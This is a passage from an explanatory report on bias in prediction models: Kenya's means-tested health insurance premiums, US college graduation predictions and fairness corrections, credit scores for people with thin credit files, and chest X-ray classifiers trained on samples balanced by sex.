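Community health promoters are in a better position to notice mistakes. About 100,000 of these government volunteers work across Kenya, and many help people fill in the questionnaire. One, whom the journalists call Grace, registers dozens of people a week in Embakasi, a crowded part of Nairobi. She said the model assigns most of them a premium of 650 shillings a month, which can be 10% or more of the income of a family below the poverty line. Promoters can prevent errors in the answers and explain how to appeal, but the model sets the premium, and Grace did not describe any way she could change it.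 Her experience cannot show how common overcharging is nationally, because she works among some of the city's poorest people.

Giving promoters more authority would bring other problems. Maritim and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier Kenyan programme that subsidised insurance for the poor and relied partly on community health workers to find them. The workers had too few resources and methods varied between places, which contributed to eligible families being left out. Interviewees also worried about proxy means testing, partly because it can miss what a community regards as poverty. Maritim and colleagues recommend checking beneficiary lists with local communities.

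Mistakes can do harm even when someone corrects them later. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, registered only after she broke her leg and needed an operation. Her premium was 650 shillings a month, but the hospital told her to pay the whole year's 7,800 shillings. Friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home, and she had the operation a week later, but she has not been able to afford further premiums or the follow-up care.

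### What has happened since May 2026

The authority still uses the means test. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a fact-checking guide from 25 November, describes the same procedure, in which households answer questions about their housing, services and composition and pay a premium of 2.75% of their estimated income. Five days later the Ministry of Health published an explainer, summarised in allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026), that presents the system as a way to share risk and protect vulnerable households.

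In July President William Ruto announced that the government would return to universal funding for university students, replacing a means-testing model that had set their support since 2023. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reported that Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to reconsider the health system too. Ruto's reason was that the student model had nearly closed most universities, which gives little evidence of whether it classified families correctly.

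Few members are paying for their cover. Ruto said in November that 33.7 million people had registered, but registered households may not be up to date with their contributions. By the end of March the authority had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Employers automatically deduct contributions for the 4.2 million formal members. If all of them are active contributors, only about 600,000 informal members are, or roughly one in twenty. High premiums may be one reason, but informal workers were not obliged to contribute before 2024, and some may see no need to pay until they are ill.

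Newer training data should soon be available. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics planned a household budget survey from July 2025 to July 2026, covering 24,480 randomly selected households across all counties, plus 960 refugee households, according to its leaflet (KNBS, 2025). Retraining the model on this survey would address IDinsight's complaint about outdated data, and perhaps some of the shortage of data from poverty pockets. But if the authority keeps the same questions and R-squared stays near 0.46 in rural areas, the new model will still, on average, place a poor household less than half as far from the mean as it really is.

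## Predicting college graduation from a national survey of US students

The Kenyan premium model made its largest errors for households far from the average. In *Inside the Black Box* (2023; published in AERA Open in 2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues trained models on a nationally representative survey to predict which US college students would graduate, and found a different problem. The models were about equally accurate for Black, Hispanic, White and Asian students, but erred in opposite directions. They were more likely to predict failure for Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, and success for White and Asian students who did not.

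### Who remains in the sample

The data come from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, which followed US tenth graders for ten years. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, first selected schools, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and then selected students at random within each school. Of the 1,220 eligible schools it approached, 750 took part (NCES, *Mathematics Coursetaking and Achievement at the End of High School*, 2008). NCES oversampled private schools and Asian students, so the data are nationally representative only after weighting (NCES, *Survey Design and Sample Sizes*). The weighted response rate was 82% in 2006 and 78% in the last round in 2012 (NCES, *Digest of Education Statistics*).

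Gándara and colleagues give their sample size as 15,244. This matches the number of students in the whole survey with a recorded race, according to the frequencies in the *ELS Codebook* (2012), so it was probably counted before the researchers narrowed the sample. They kept only students who had attended a four-year college, and in an early version of the paper they based their main results on students with no missing answers. A companion paper by some of the same researchers shows how much excluding students with missing answers can shrink the data (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021, *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*). The table compares the unweighted shares of each group.

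| Group | Full survey (15,244) | Four-year college students (5,521) | Complete records only (1,235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.0% | 66.1% | 71.8% |
| Black | 13.3% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Hispanic | 14.5% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Asian | 9.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| More than one race | 4.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

The full survey also included 130 American Indian and Alaska Native students, who are not among the five groups that either paper compared.

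Restricting the data to four-year colleges lowers the Black share of the sample because Black students are less likely than White students to attend them. Among the tenth graders of 2002, 86.2% of White and 81.5% of Black students enrolled in higher education. Of those who enrolled, 57.5% of White and 44.5% of Black students attended a four-year institution (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Tracking the Educational Progress of Black Millennials*), or about half of all White students and 36% of all Black students. The restriction is reasonable for a model that four-year colleges will use, but the sample no longer represents the whole age group.

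Dropping incomplete records is harder to justify. In the companion paper, doing so kept 24% of the White students at four-year colleges but only 17% of the Black students. The students who remained were also more likely to have graduated. In the early version of *Inside the Black Box*, 63% of Black students with complete records had graduated, compared with 54% in one of the companion paper's test sets, where the researchers filled in missing answers with estimates. Among all Black tenth graders, including those who never went to college, 19.8% had a bachelor's degree by 2012, compared with nearly 40% of White tenth graders, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Tracking the Educational Progress of 21st-Century African American Students* (2014).

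The early version of the main study gives the Black graduation rate as 62.766%, which is what 59 graduates out of 94 students would produce. The companion paper also had 94 Black students with complete records, even though it used a longer list of variables, which could have made more records incomplete. The fifth of them set aside for testing is about 19 students. Gándara and colleagues repeated the analysis with missing answers filled in and found little difference for three of their four model types. Anahideh and colleagues found that filling in missing answers improved accuracy but widened several gaps for Black and Hispanic students.

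### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The models predicted whether a student had earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school. In the early version of the paper, they used 29 variables that colleges commonly use, such as test scores, family composition and parents' education. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) reports that the models also used grades from the first year of college. The researchers compared decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They randomly split the data 30 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, keeping the mix of races and outcomes the same in both parts, and averaged the results. The four types were about equally accurate.

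A press release from the American Educational Research Association (AERA) reports the error rates (AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, 2024). Together with a group's graduation rate, they determine the model's overall accuracy for that group:

accuracy = (share who graduated × share of those predicted to succeed) + (share who did not graduate × share of those predicted to fail)

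For Black students this is 0.63 × 0.81 + 0.37 × 0.67, or about 76%. The table uses the graduation rates from the early version of the paper. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Group | Graduated | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed | Overall accuracy | Predictions of failure that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76% | 12% | 65% | 75% | 48% |
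| Asian | 74% | 6% | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Black | 63% | 19% | 33% | 76% | 68% |
| Hispanic | 67% | 21% | 28% | 77% | 62% |

With the lower graduation rates in the companion paper's filled-in data, accuracy is again similar across groups, at between 73% and 76%. In the press release, Gándara says the models "yield less accurate results for Black and Hispanic students". This is true for Black and Hispanic students who graduated, but not for Black and Hispanic students overall. A later version of the companion study, *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success* (Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues, 2024), is consistent with this. In figures the researchers sent to a reviewer, a support vector model's accuracy for Black students and for Hispanic students was within about one percentage point of its accuracy for everyone else.

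Even so, the models were more informative about Black students than about White students, despite being equally accurate for both. Predicting that every student would graduate would be right for 76% of White students, slightly more often than the models were, but for only 63% of Black students, 13 points less often than the models. The models also look less biased against Black students if we start from the predictions instead of the outcomes. Among the students they predicted would fail to graduate, about two thirds of Black students but only about half of White students did fail.

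### How graduation rates shape the errors

Error rates can differ between groups even when a model uses its inputs equally well for everyone. Suppose a model gives each student in two groups either an 80% or a 20% chance of graduating, and these chances are correct for both groups. The college predicts that every student with an 80% chance will graduate.

| Per 100 students | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
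| Students with an 80% chance | 90 | 70 |
| of whom graduate | 72 | 56 |
| Students with a 20% chance | 10 | 30 |
| of whom graduate | 2 | 6 |
| Graduates in total | 74 | 62 |
| Graduates predicted to fail | 2 of 74 (3%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Non-graduates predicted to succeed | 18 of 26 (69%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |

The model is right for 80% of the students in each group. A score of 80% means the same in both groups, but group B has more students with low scores. Graduates from group B are therefore more likely than those from group A to have low scores, and non-graduates from group A are more likely than those from group B to have high scores. The graduation rates and the errors among non-graduates in this example are close to those for Asian and Black students in the survey.

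A college could equalise the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but it would then treat students from different groups differently even when they had the same chance of graduating. The errors in the example can't be reduced with the original inputs, but more informative inputs would narrow the gap without separate cutoffs. If the two possible scores were 95% and 5%, and the graduation rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly predict success for about 15% of non-graduates in group A and 8% in group B. The gap would shrink from 32 points to about 6.

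However, different graduation rates cannot explain all the results. Hispanic students graduated more often than Black students, so graduation rates alone would lead the models to falsely predict failure less often for Hispanic students, but they did so slightly more often. Asian students graduated slightly less often than White students but received the most optimistic predictions. The difference between Black and Hispanic students could be chance if the published rates come from samples as small as those in the early version. With about 19 Black students in a test set, of whom about seven did not graduate, one student changes the error rate among non-graduates by 14 points. Averaging over 30 splits reduces the effect of any one split, but all 30 reuse the same students, so chance differences in who was sampled remain.

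Gándara and Anahideh suggest other causes. College entrance exams predict performance more accurately for White and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students, and the models lack information on things that may matter especially to minority students, such as family support or how welcoming a campus is. In the working-paper version of *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, a study of community colleges, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) similarly attribute part of the bias they found to administrative data that predict success less well for Black students than for White students, particularly among new students. They conclude that collecting additional data could reduce this bias.

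### Four attempted corrections

Gándara and colleagues tried two methods that change the data before training and two that change the training. All four required one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group, so the researchers combined White with Asian students, and Black with Hispanic and multiracial students. They measured the effects on each racial group separately.

The first method was reweighting, which made successful students from the disadvantaged group count for more. The usual formula chooses weights that make graduation unrelated to group in the training data. If 74% of all students and 66% of the disadvantaged group graduate, each graduate from that group counts as 74/66, or 1.12 students, and each non-graduate as 26/34, or 0.76. Reweighting did not effectively reduce the bias in the early version's main comparison, which used random forests. The researchers inferred that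 a shortage of successful minority students in the training data was not a key source of the bias.

Anyone who blames the gap on unrepresentative data would naturally suggest adding such students. The result is evidence against the idea that the models simply gave these students too little influence. It is weaker evidence about collecting more data, since reweighting cannot show what a model would learn from several hundred more Black graduates. The adjustment was also mild and treated three different groups as one. The early version goes further, attributing the bias mainly to systemic and historical discrimination. Discrimination may well explain why graduation rates differ, but the failure of reweighting rules out only one alternative explanation.

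At a reviewer's request, Nezami and colleagues tried another way of rebalancing the data for a support vector model, adding artificial records of students who did not graduate, the rarer outcome. Test accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. They reported a marginal reduction in unfairness within specific subgroups, but in their figures the gap between Black graduates and all other graduates in false predictions of failure grew from 7 to 24 percentage points. This was a single comparison, and because the added records were of students who did not graduate, it does not test whether adding records of minority students who graduated would help.

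The second method, disparate impact removal, altered the other variables so that their distributions overlapped across groups, which makes it harder for a model to infer race from, say, a student's native language. It made the predictions fairer for Black students but less fair for Hispanic students. It also increased White students' advantage on two of the four measures of fairness.

The other two methods built fairness into training. Exponentiated gradient reduction looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint, and the meta fair classifier does something similar for a wide range of fairness measures. In the early version, exponentiated gradient reduction barely changed the gaps. The meta fair classifier made predictions fairer for Hispanic students on all four measures but less fair for Black students on two. The published version is more positive, concluding that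 fairness constraints generally worked better than changing the data, although no method eliminated the disparities.

The early version also reports that the meta fair classifier raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while the other methods lowered it by 1 or 2. A constraint limits which models the training can choose, so it should not produce a gain that large over a well-tuned model trained on the same data. The difference is also too big to be explained by chance in the test sets. The baseline may have been badly tuned, or the two models may have differed in more than the constraint, such as in how the software prepared the data. Until someone explains the gain, it is poor evidence that fairness and accuracy improve together.

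Gándara and Anahideh report that constraints during training reduced false predictions of failure for Hispanic graduates from 21% to about 2%. A model could achieve this by predicting success for almost every Hispanic student, and their account does not include the number of Hispanic non-graduates the corrected models classified as likely to succeed. That number may matter more to a college that wants to find students who need help.

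### Admission or extra support

The same predictions have opposite effects depending on how a college uses them. If a college rejected applicants who were predicted not to graduate, then at the rates above it would reject about 119 out of 1,000 Black applicants who would have graduated, compared with 91 out of 1,000 White applicants, even though fewer of the Black applicants would have graduated overall. For the same numbers of applicants, it would also accept about 156 White applicants who would not graduate, compared with 123 Black applicants.

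If the college instead offers tutoring to everyone the model expects to fail, it would reach 67% of the Black students who would otherwise not graduate, but only 35% of the White ones. It would also offer tutoring to the 119 Black students who would have graduated anyway, which costs the college money but may do them little harm. Gándara and colleagues also make this distinction, and expect biased models to direct more support to minority students. They cite researchers who advise against using such models for admissions at all.

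Anahideh told Education Week (2024) that models could save admissions officers from going through applicants' data one by one. But the study's inputs included first-year college grades, which an admissions office would not have. A model without those grades could have quite different error rates.

The expected benefit in student support is also uncertain. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) studied two community college models, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. They found that if colleges used either model to target help, bias would leave fewer Black students receiving it. This can happen when a model overestimates the chances of Black students near the cutoff. Gándara and colleagues' results suggest the opposite error, so a college cannot assume that its own model errs in the direction they found.

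Optimistic predictions can also harm a marginalised group. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but typical international student who struggles with coursework in his third language. International students at the college usually finish, so the model gives him a high score and his adviser never contacts him. A second student is the first in her family to attend college and is doing well, but the model flags her because of her postal code and other things she cannot change. She takes up one of the adviser's few appointments and feels that the college doubts she belongs there.

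Flagging a student helps only if the support works and the people offering it still expect the student to succeed. McConvey and colleagues note that little evidence shows the help these systems trigger reduces dropout. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) says that a risk label can reduce the support a student receives and so bring about the predicted failure, and it recommends that colleges measure whether flagging helps or harms. In an interview, Gándara said that staff with low expectations might give up on a Black or Latino student, while others might see it as their job to prove the model wrong (IHEP's *How can colleges use predictive algorithms equitably?*, 2024). She also warned colleges against steering students into courses or majors where their predicted chances of success are higher, because this can reduce their later earnings.

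Gándara and Anahideh advise colleges to explain which factors influence a prediction, to teach staff about bias in the models, and to treat the prediction as one source of information among several. They recommend checking accuracy and fairness regularly, since both can change as new data arrive, and using more than one measure of fairness. In admissions, the error that matters most is probably rejecting students who would have graduated, while in tutoring it is probably failing to notice students who will not graduate.

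Many colleges buy their models and cannot follow all of this advice. Gándara and Anahideh suggest that these colleges ask vendors for regular performance updates. McConvey and colleagues examined what a college could do on its own, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a model, treated it as if a vendor controlled it, and tested six corrections that did not require changing it. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged.

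## Credit scores for Americans with thin credit files

A US credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. The two main brands, FICO and VantageScore, calculate their scores from reports that three private credit bureaus compile on people's past and current loans. Someone who has had few loans, or started borrowing recently, has a thin file. Someone with almost no record gets no score. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) cites an official estimate that 11% of consumers have no score, with young, low-income and minority people most affected.

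*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Having too few people from these groups in the data cannot explain the gap. The study linked TransUnion credit records of 50 million people to a marketing database that covers nearly the whole US population. The researchers sampled people at random from that database, with extra draws from several disadvantaged groups and areas. The gap was essentially the same when they compared equal numbers of people from each group.

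The records did not include race, so Blattner and Nelson inferred it from names and addresses. They combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one group and defined low-income applicants as the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes.

### Judging applicants whom lenders refused

Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Studying only approved applicants would avoid this problem but distort the comparison, because lenders do not refuse people at random. The study also included more refusals (27.4 million) than approvals (20.3 million). The researchers counted an application as refused if no new mortgage appeared on the person's report within three quarters, so the refusals probably include some people who changed their minds.

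Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt (a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line) in the two years after applying. About 91% of refused applicants had some form of credit during that time.

Researchers can test this method on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments are also visible. Among those who defaulted on another loan, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. But the method missed 65% of the people who fell behind on their mortgages. It is better at measuring general trouble with debt, which credit scores are also meant to predict, than at measuring mortgage default.

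A credit score's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, a difference of 7%. This means it put such pairs in the wrong order about 20% of the time for minority applicants and 14% of the time for others. For low-income applicants, the AUC was 0.787, or 9% below the 0.868 for everyone else.

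The racial gap was smaller, at 3%, in a check that used borrowers' self-reported race. The researchers expected this because the check covered only approved mortgages, and lenders had already screened out many applicants.

### A fault in the model or in the records

A credit score can be less accurate for one group because the scoring model is wrong for that group. For instance, the best prediction rule may differ by race, but US law forbids lenders to use race in the model. A developer could fix this by training the model differently. The score can also be less accurate because the group's credit reports contain too little information to distinguish people who will repay from people who won't, and a different model cannot fix that. In the May 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and Nelson called these problems "modeling bias" and "data bias". In the June version, they renamed them approximation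 error and data error, and separated out irreducible error, which would remain even with the best possible data.

To find out which mattered more, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. Their most accurate model used 219 variables from the credit reports and XGBoost, a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then trained a separate model for each group, and tried reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. The table gives the AUC of each version.

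| Model | Minority | Non-minority | Gap | Low-income | Higher-income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.055 | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.086 |
| XGBoost, one model for all | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.047 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.048 | 0.814 | 0.888 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, reweighted | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.046 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.076 |

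Training separate models for the two groups and reweighting changed almost nothing, much as reweighting had done little for the college graduation models. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that one rule suits both groups. XGBoost may instead have already inferred group membership from the other variables, but a much simpler model with 35 variables, which predicted membership less accurately, gained no more from separate training.

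The contents of the credit reports mattered more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by how thick the file was, whether it included a mortgage and how serious any past defaults were. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

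Thin files account for only part of that figure. About 43% of minority applicants had held fewer than nine accounts in their lives or had less than ten years of credit history, compared with 30% of non-minority applicants. The difference in past defaults was larger, as about 53% of minority applicants had at some point been at least 90 days behind on a debt, compared with 32% of non-minority applicants. Credit scores are less accurate for people with such a record.

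The rest of the gap was concentrated among applicants who had never defaulted. For those with thin but clean files, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. Adding payday loan records to the models did not narrow the gap, although some of these applicants might have had such loans, which payday lenders do not report to the main bureaus. The abstract of the study's 2022 version also lists non-traditional bureau data among the remedies that failed. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. They could not rule out that other data, such as bank account records, would help.

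### How noise turns into a refusal

Suppose Maria and Dan are equally safe borrowers, each with a 1% chance of missing any given payment. A lender refuses anyone who has missed more than 2% of the payments on file. Maria has had a mortgage, a car loan and several cards, and she missed three of the 300 payments on her file, or 1%. Dan has had one card for 25 months and missed the first of his 25 payments, or 4%. The lender approves Maria and refuses Dan.

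Bad luck like Dan's is common in a thin file. The chance of missing at least one of 25 payments is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The lender would refuse Maria only if she missed seven or more of her 300 payments, and the chance of that is about 3%.

Thin files also make risky borrowers harder to identify. Someone with a 5% chance of missing each payment has a 28% chance of a spotless record over 25 payments, but less than a 1% chance of staying within the lender's limit on missed payments over 300. Real scores use many more variables but have the same weakness. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the study, a single missed payment many years ago can disproportionately lower the score of someone with a thin file, and a short credit history itself lowers a score.

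A lender that knows a thin file is unreliable can give it less weight and assume the applicant is closer to average. This helps Dan a little. But if people with thin files default more often, it hurts safe applicants with short, clean records. The Kenyan model similarly pulled its estimates for poor households toward the mean.

Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending to measure how much noise credit scores contain. In it, a score is a borrower's true creditworthiness plus a random error, and the lender combines the score with other information, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The estimates draw on how closely scores and defaults move together, and on loans that banks made shortly before regulators examined their lending in poorer areas. Banks approve more people at such times, so the extra loans show how often borderline applicants default. If borderline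 borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, lenders must be good at telling risky applicants from safe ones.

The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants, and about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income applicants.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups. The table shows the results for minority applicants. "Wrongly refused" means the lender would have approved the person if it had known their true risk.

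| | Actual precision | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Minority approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Non-minority approval rate | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Gap in approval rates | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Minority applicants wrongly refused | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Minority applicants wrongly approved | 14.1% | 5.1% |

In the simulation, more precise scores removed almost half of the racial gap in approvals. Differences in people's actual risk of default, which the simulation left unchanged, partly explain the remaining gap.

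The benefit did not extend to low-income applicants as a group. The gap in their approval rates narrowed only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, and the share wrongly refused rose from 6.2% to 8.6%, while fewer were wrongly approved. These estimates are less certain because the bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants.

The other information that lenders collect makes up for some of the noise in credit scores. When lenders in the simulation had only the score, the share of applicants wrongly refused rose from 9.7% to 14.0% among minority applicants and from 3.2% to 3.9% among non-minority applicants.

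### How refusal keeps a file thin

An applicant who is refused a mortgage doesn't add the monthly payments to their file that a borrower does, and may apply for the next loan with a file nearly as thin as before. Sampling more people would not break this cycle, because no lender created the missing records.

Blattner and Nelson call this pattern "credit score hysteresis", by analogy with unemployment that persists because people have been out of work. They present it as a likely consequence of their results, but they did not track refused applicants' files over time. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked administrative records for the US population and found that Black adults and people from low-income families already had significantly lower scores by age 25, and that the differences lasted throughout adulthood. This would be expected if refusals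 keep files thin, but lasting differences in income or wealth could also produce it.

In a 2022 working paper, which the Chicago Booth page summarises, Blattner, Nelson and Jacob Hartwig studied the more than 30 million US adults who do not use formal consumer credit. The paper estimates that lending to most of them would be worthwhile if lenders knew their true risk. It also considers removing past defaults from credit reports sooner. This would help some people escape what the paper calls the "no history trap", but lenders would also stop making some loans.

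### A better model that narrowed the gap

Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion about modelling. They used a nationally representative panel of one million households, drawn at random from everyone with an Experian credit report. Their model combined a neural network with boosted decision trees and used 79 variables from the reports. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later, repeating this for each quarter from 2006 to 2016.

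The model's AUC was 0.881 for minority borrowers, up from 0.802 with a widely used credit score, and 0.855 for the lowest-income fifth of borrowers, up from 0.735. Accuracy improved less for everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy describe this result as contrary to Blattner and Nelson, because they conclude from it that a better algorithm can help marginalised borrowers despite the flaws in their records.

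The two studies disagree less than this suggests. In Blattner and Nelson's study, XGBoost also made predictions much more accurate for minority applicants. Its AUC for them (0.840) was higher than VantageScore's for non-minority applicants (0.829). The studies differ in how much other people gained. The last column of the table shows how much each new model reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order (one minus the AUC).

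| Study and group | AUC of existing score | AUC of new model | Reduction in wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson: minority | 0.774 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Non-minority | 0.829 | 0.887 | 34% |
| Low-income | 0.744 | 0.814 | 27% |
| Higher-income | 0.830 | 0.891 | 36% |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: minority | 0.802 | 0.881 | 40% |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 | 34% |
| Low-income | 0.735 | 0.855 | 45% |
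| Higher-income | 0.867 | 0.908 | 31% |

In the first study, the better model reduced errors slightly more for the advantaged groups, and the AUC gaps narrowed by only 10% to 15%. In the second, it helped the disadvantaged groups more, and the gaps narrowed by 53% for minority borrowers and 60% for low-income borrowers.

The results may differ partly because the studies covered different people. Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit report, and 93% of their low-income borrowers had thin files. Among the low-income mortgage applicants in the other study, about 69% did, under a slightly different definition. A model that handles thin files well can improve more on the existing score when more people have them. The studies also used different models, benchmark scores and group definitions, and neither team ran its model on the other's data, so we cannot tell how much each difference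 matters.

The second study weakens the claim that the records are at fault. Albanesi and Vamossy calculated what would happen if low-income borrowers had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else. The existing score's AUC for them would rise by 0.040, while the new model's would fall by 0.005. Thin files therefore seriously handicapped the existing score but not the new model. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the make-up of files explains about half of the gap, but they also used an existing score, VantageScore, so their estimate may include some poor handling of thin files as well as missing information. Even the new model left AUC gaps of 0.029 and 0.053, though, and Albanesi and Vamossy agree that more informative variables could raise accuracy further for these groups.

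Better accuracy also does not guarantee better access to credit. In the full panel, minority borrowers who did not default rose about 2 percentiles in the new model's ranking, equivalent to 11 points on the credit score. But in this analysis "minority" meant living in a ZIP code where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. When Albanesi and Vamossy used the recorded race of mortgage holders instead, minority borrowers, including those who did not default, fell about one percentile relative to other mortgage holders. They suggest that having a mortgage helps a borrower more under the existing score than under their model, and that minority borrowers who get one are an especially select group.

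### Bank account and rent data

Lenders could look elsewhere when credit reports contain too little information. Bank account records show income, savings and spending, even for people who have never borrowed. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), written for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, tested such data using accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A traditional model had an AUC of 0.865. Adding bank data raised the AUC by 0.003, switching to machine learning raised it by 0.018, and doing both raised it by 0.020. With a cautious limit on risk, the traditional model's approval rate was 65.2%, and these changes raised it by 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points respectively. Predictions improved for every racial, income and credit history group studied.

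These small gains from bank data are weak evidence about people with thin files, because the sample included few of them. The way the researchers linked their sources also skewed the data toward people with good scores and higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more people with little credit history, but they could not confirm this.

Rent is another possible source of data, since it is often a household's largest regular payment but rarely appears in credit reports. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that about 13% of US renters had their rent reported to a credit bureau in 2025. Using a national survey weighted to represent renters, Toh estimates that reporting could substantially improve the scores of about 43% of renters, while another 17% would gain only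 modestly or could lose. The survey did not include credit files, so the estimate assumes that renters who described their scores as fair or worse, or did not give them, had thin files. Some of these renters may instead have thick files with poor repayment records, so Toh treats the share who could benefit as an upper bound.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of rent reporting with affordable housing providers. Tenants chose whether to take part, and the researchers reported some participants' rent immediately and the others' four months later (GlobeSt, *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters*, 2025). Renters who opted in were 12% more likely to have a credit score of at least 601, the start of the "near-prime" range, according to The Real Deal's *Tenant rent payment reporting on the rise*. Volunteers may pay more reliably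 than other tenants, so a programme that enrolled everyone could have a different effect.

The trial reported only tenants' on-time payments. Also reporting missed payments would give lenders more information, but it could hurt people who are already struggling. Among renters who had been refused credit, had not applied for credit they wanted or had turned to alternative lenders, Toh found that 31% had a low or missing score and had also fallen behind on rent. Among other renters the figure was 9%. NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022), a brief by US consumer lawyers, opposes reporting missed rent because many landlords reject applicants with any record of late payment. It warns that this could help some better-off people without credit histories while making other renters homeless.

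Reporting only on-time payments avoids this harm, but it may raise scores without making them much more accurate. A tenant who paid late twice in a year would have ten on-time payments on file and no late ones, which could look much like the record of a tenant who started renting ten months ago and always paid on time.

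## Chest X-rays and brain scans trained on balanced samples

A medical image, like a credit report, can contain less usable information about some people than about others. A model may then be less accurate for one group even when every group supplies the same number of images. Researchers have tested this by varying the mix of patients in training datasets of constant size. Their images come from hospitals and research volunteers, not national samples. But women are about half of the population, so a dataset balanced by sex is close to nationally representative in that respect.

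### More women in the training data

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers used the NIH dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from a US research hospital, 43.5% of which were of women. They trained a neural network to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and set the share of women in the training data at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUC separately for each sex.

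Models trained only on men were consistently less accurate for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, average accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with equal numbers. Raising the share of women from half to all did not significantly improve accuracy for women. The pattern was the same in a second dataset, CheXpert, and with two other types of network.

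Balanced training data therefore gave each sex about the best accuracy possible in this experiment, but accuracy still differed between the sexes. Petersen and colleagues point out that even models trained only on women were less accurate for women than for men on some diseases, such as pneumothorax and pleural thickening. The gap for these diseases was larger when the training data had equal numbers of women and men. No disease showed a clear gap in women's favour.

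### What makes a task harder for one group

One proposed cause is breast tissue, which blocks some of the X-rays and leaves the lung behind it underexposed. Human radiologists have the same difficulty. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the shadow can hide signs of disease and often makes examining the lowest part of the lungs less effective in women.

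If this explanation is right, the task itself is harder for women, and the gap is part of the irreducible error. Suppose a model looks for a single sign of disease that averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people, and the image adds random noise with a standard deviation of s. The best possible AUC is then Φ(2 / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 1 for men and 1.5 for women, the best AUC is 0.92 for men and 0.83 for women, however many images of women the model is trained on.

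Petersen and colleagues write that a task can also be harder for one group when the inputs leave out something that affects that group more. Hormone levels, for example, matter in many diagnoses and vary more in women than in men. Older patients more often have several diseases at once, which can make each one harder to predict.

### Breast tissue or chest drains

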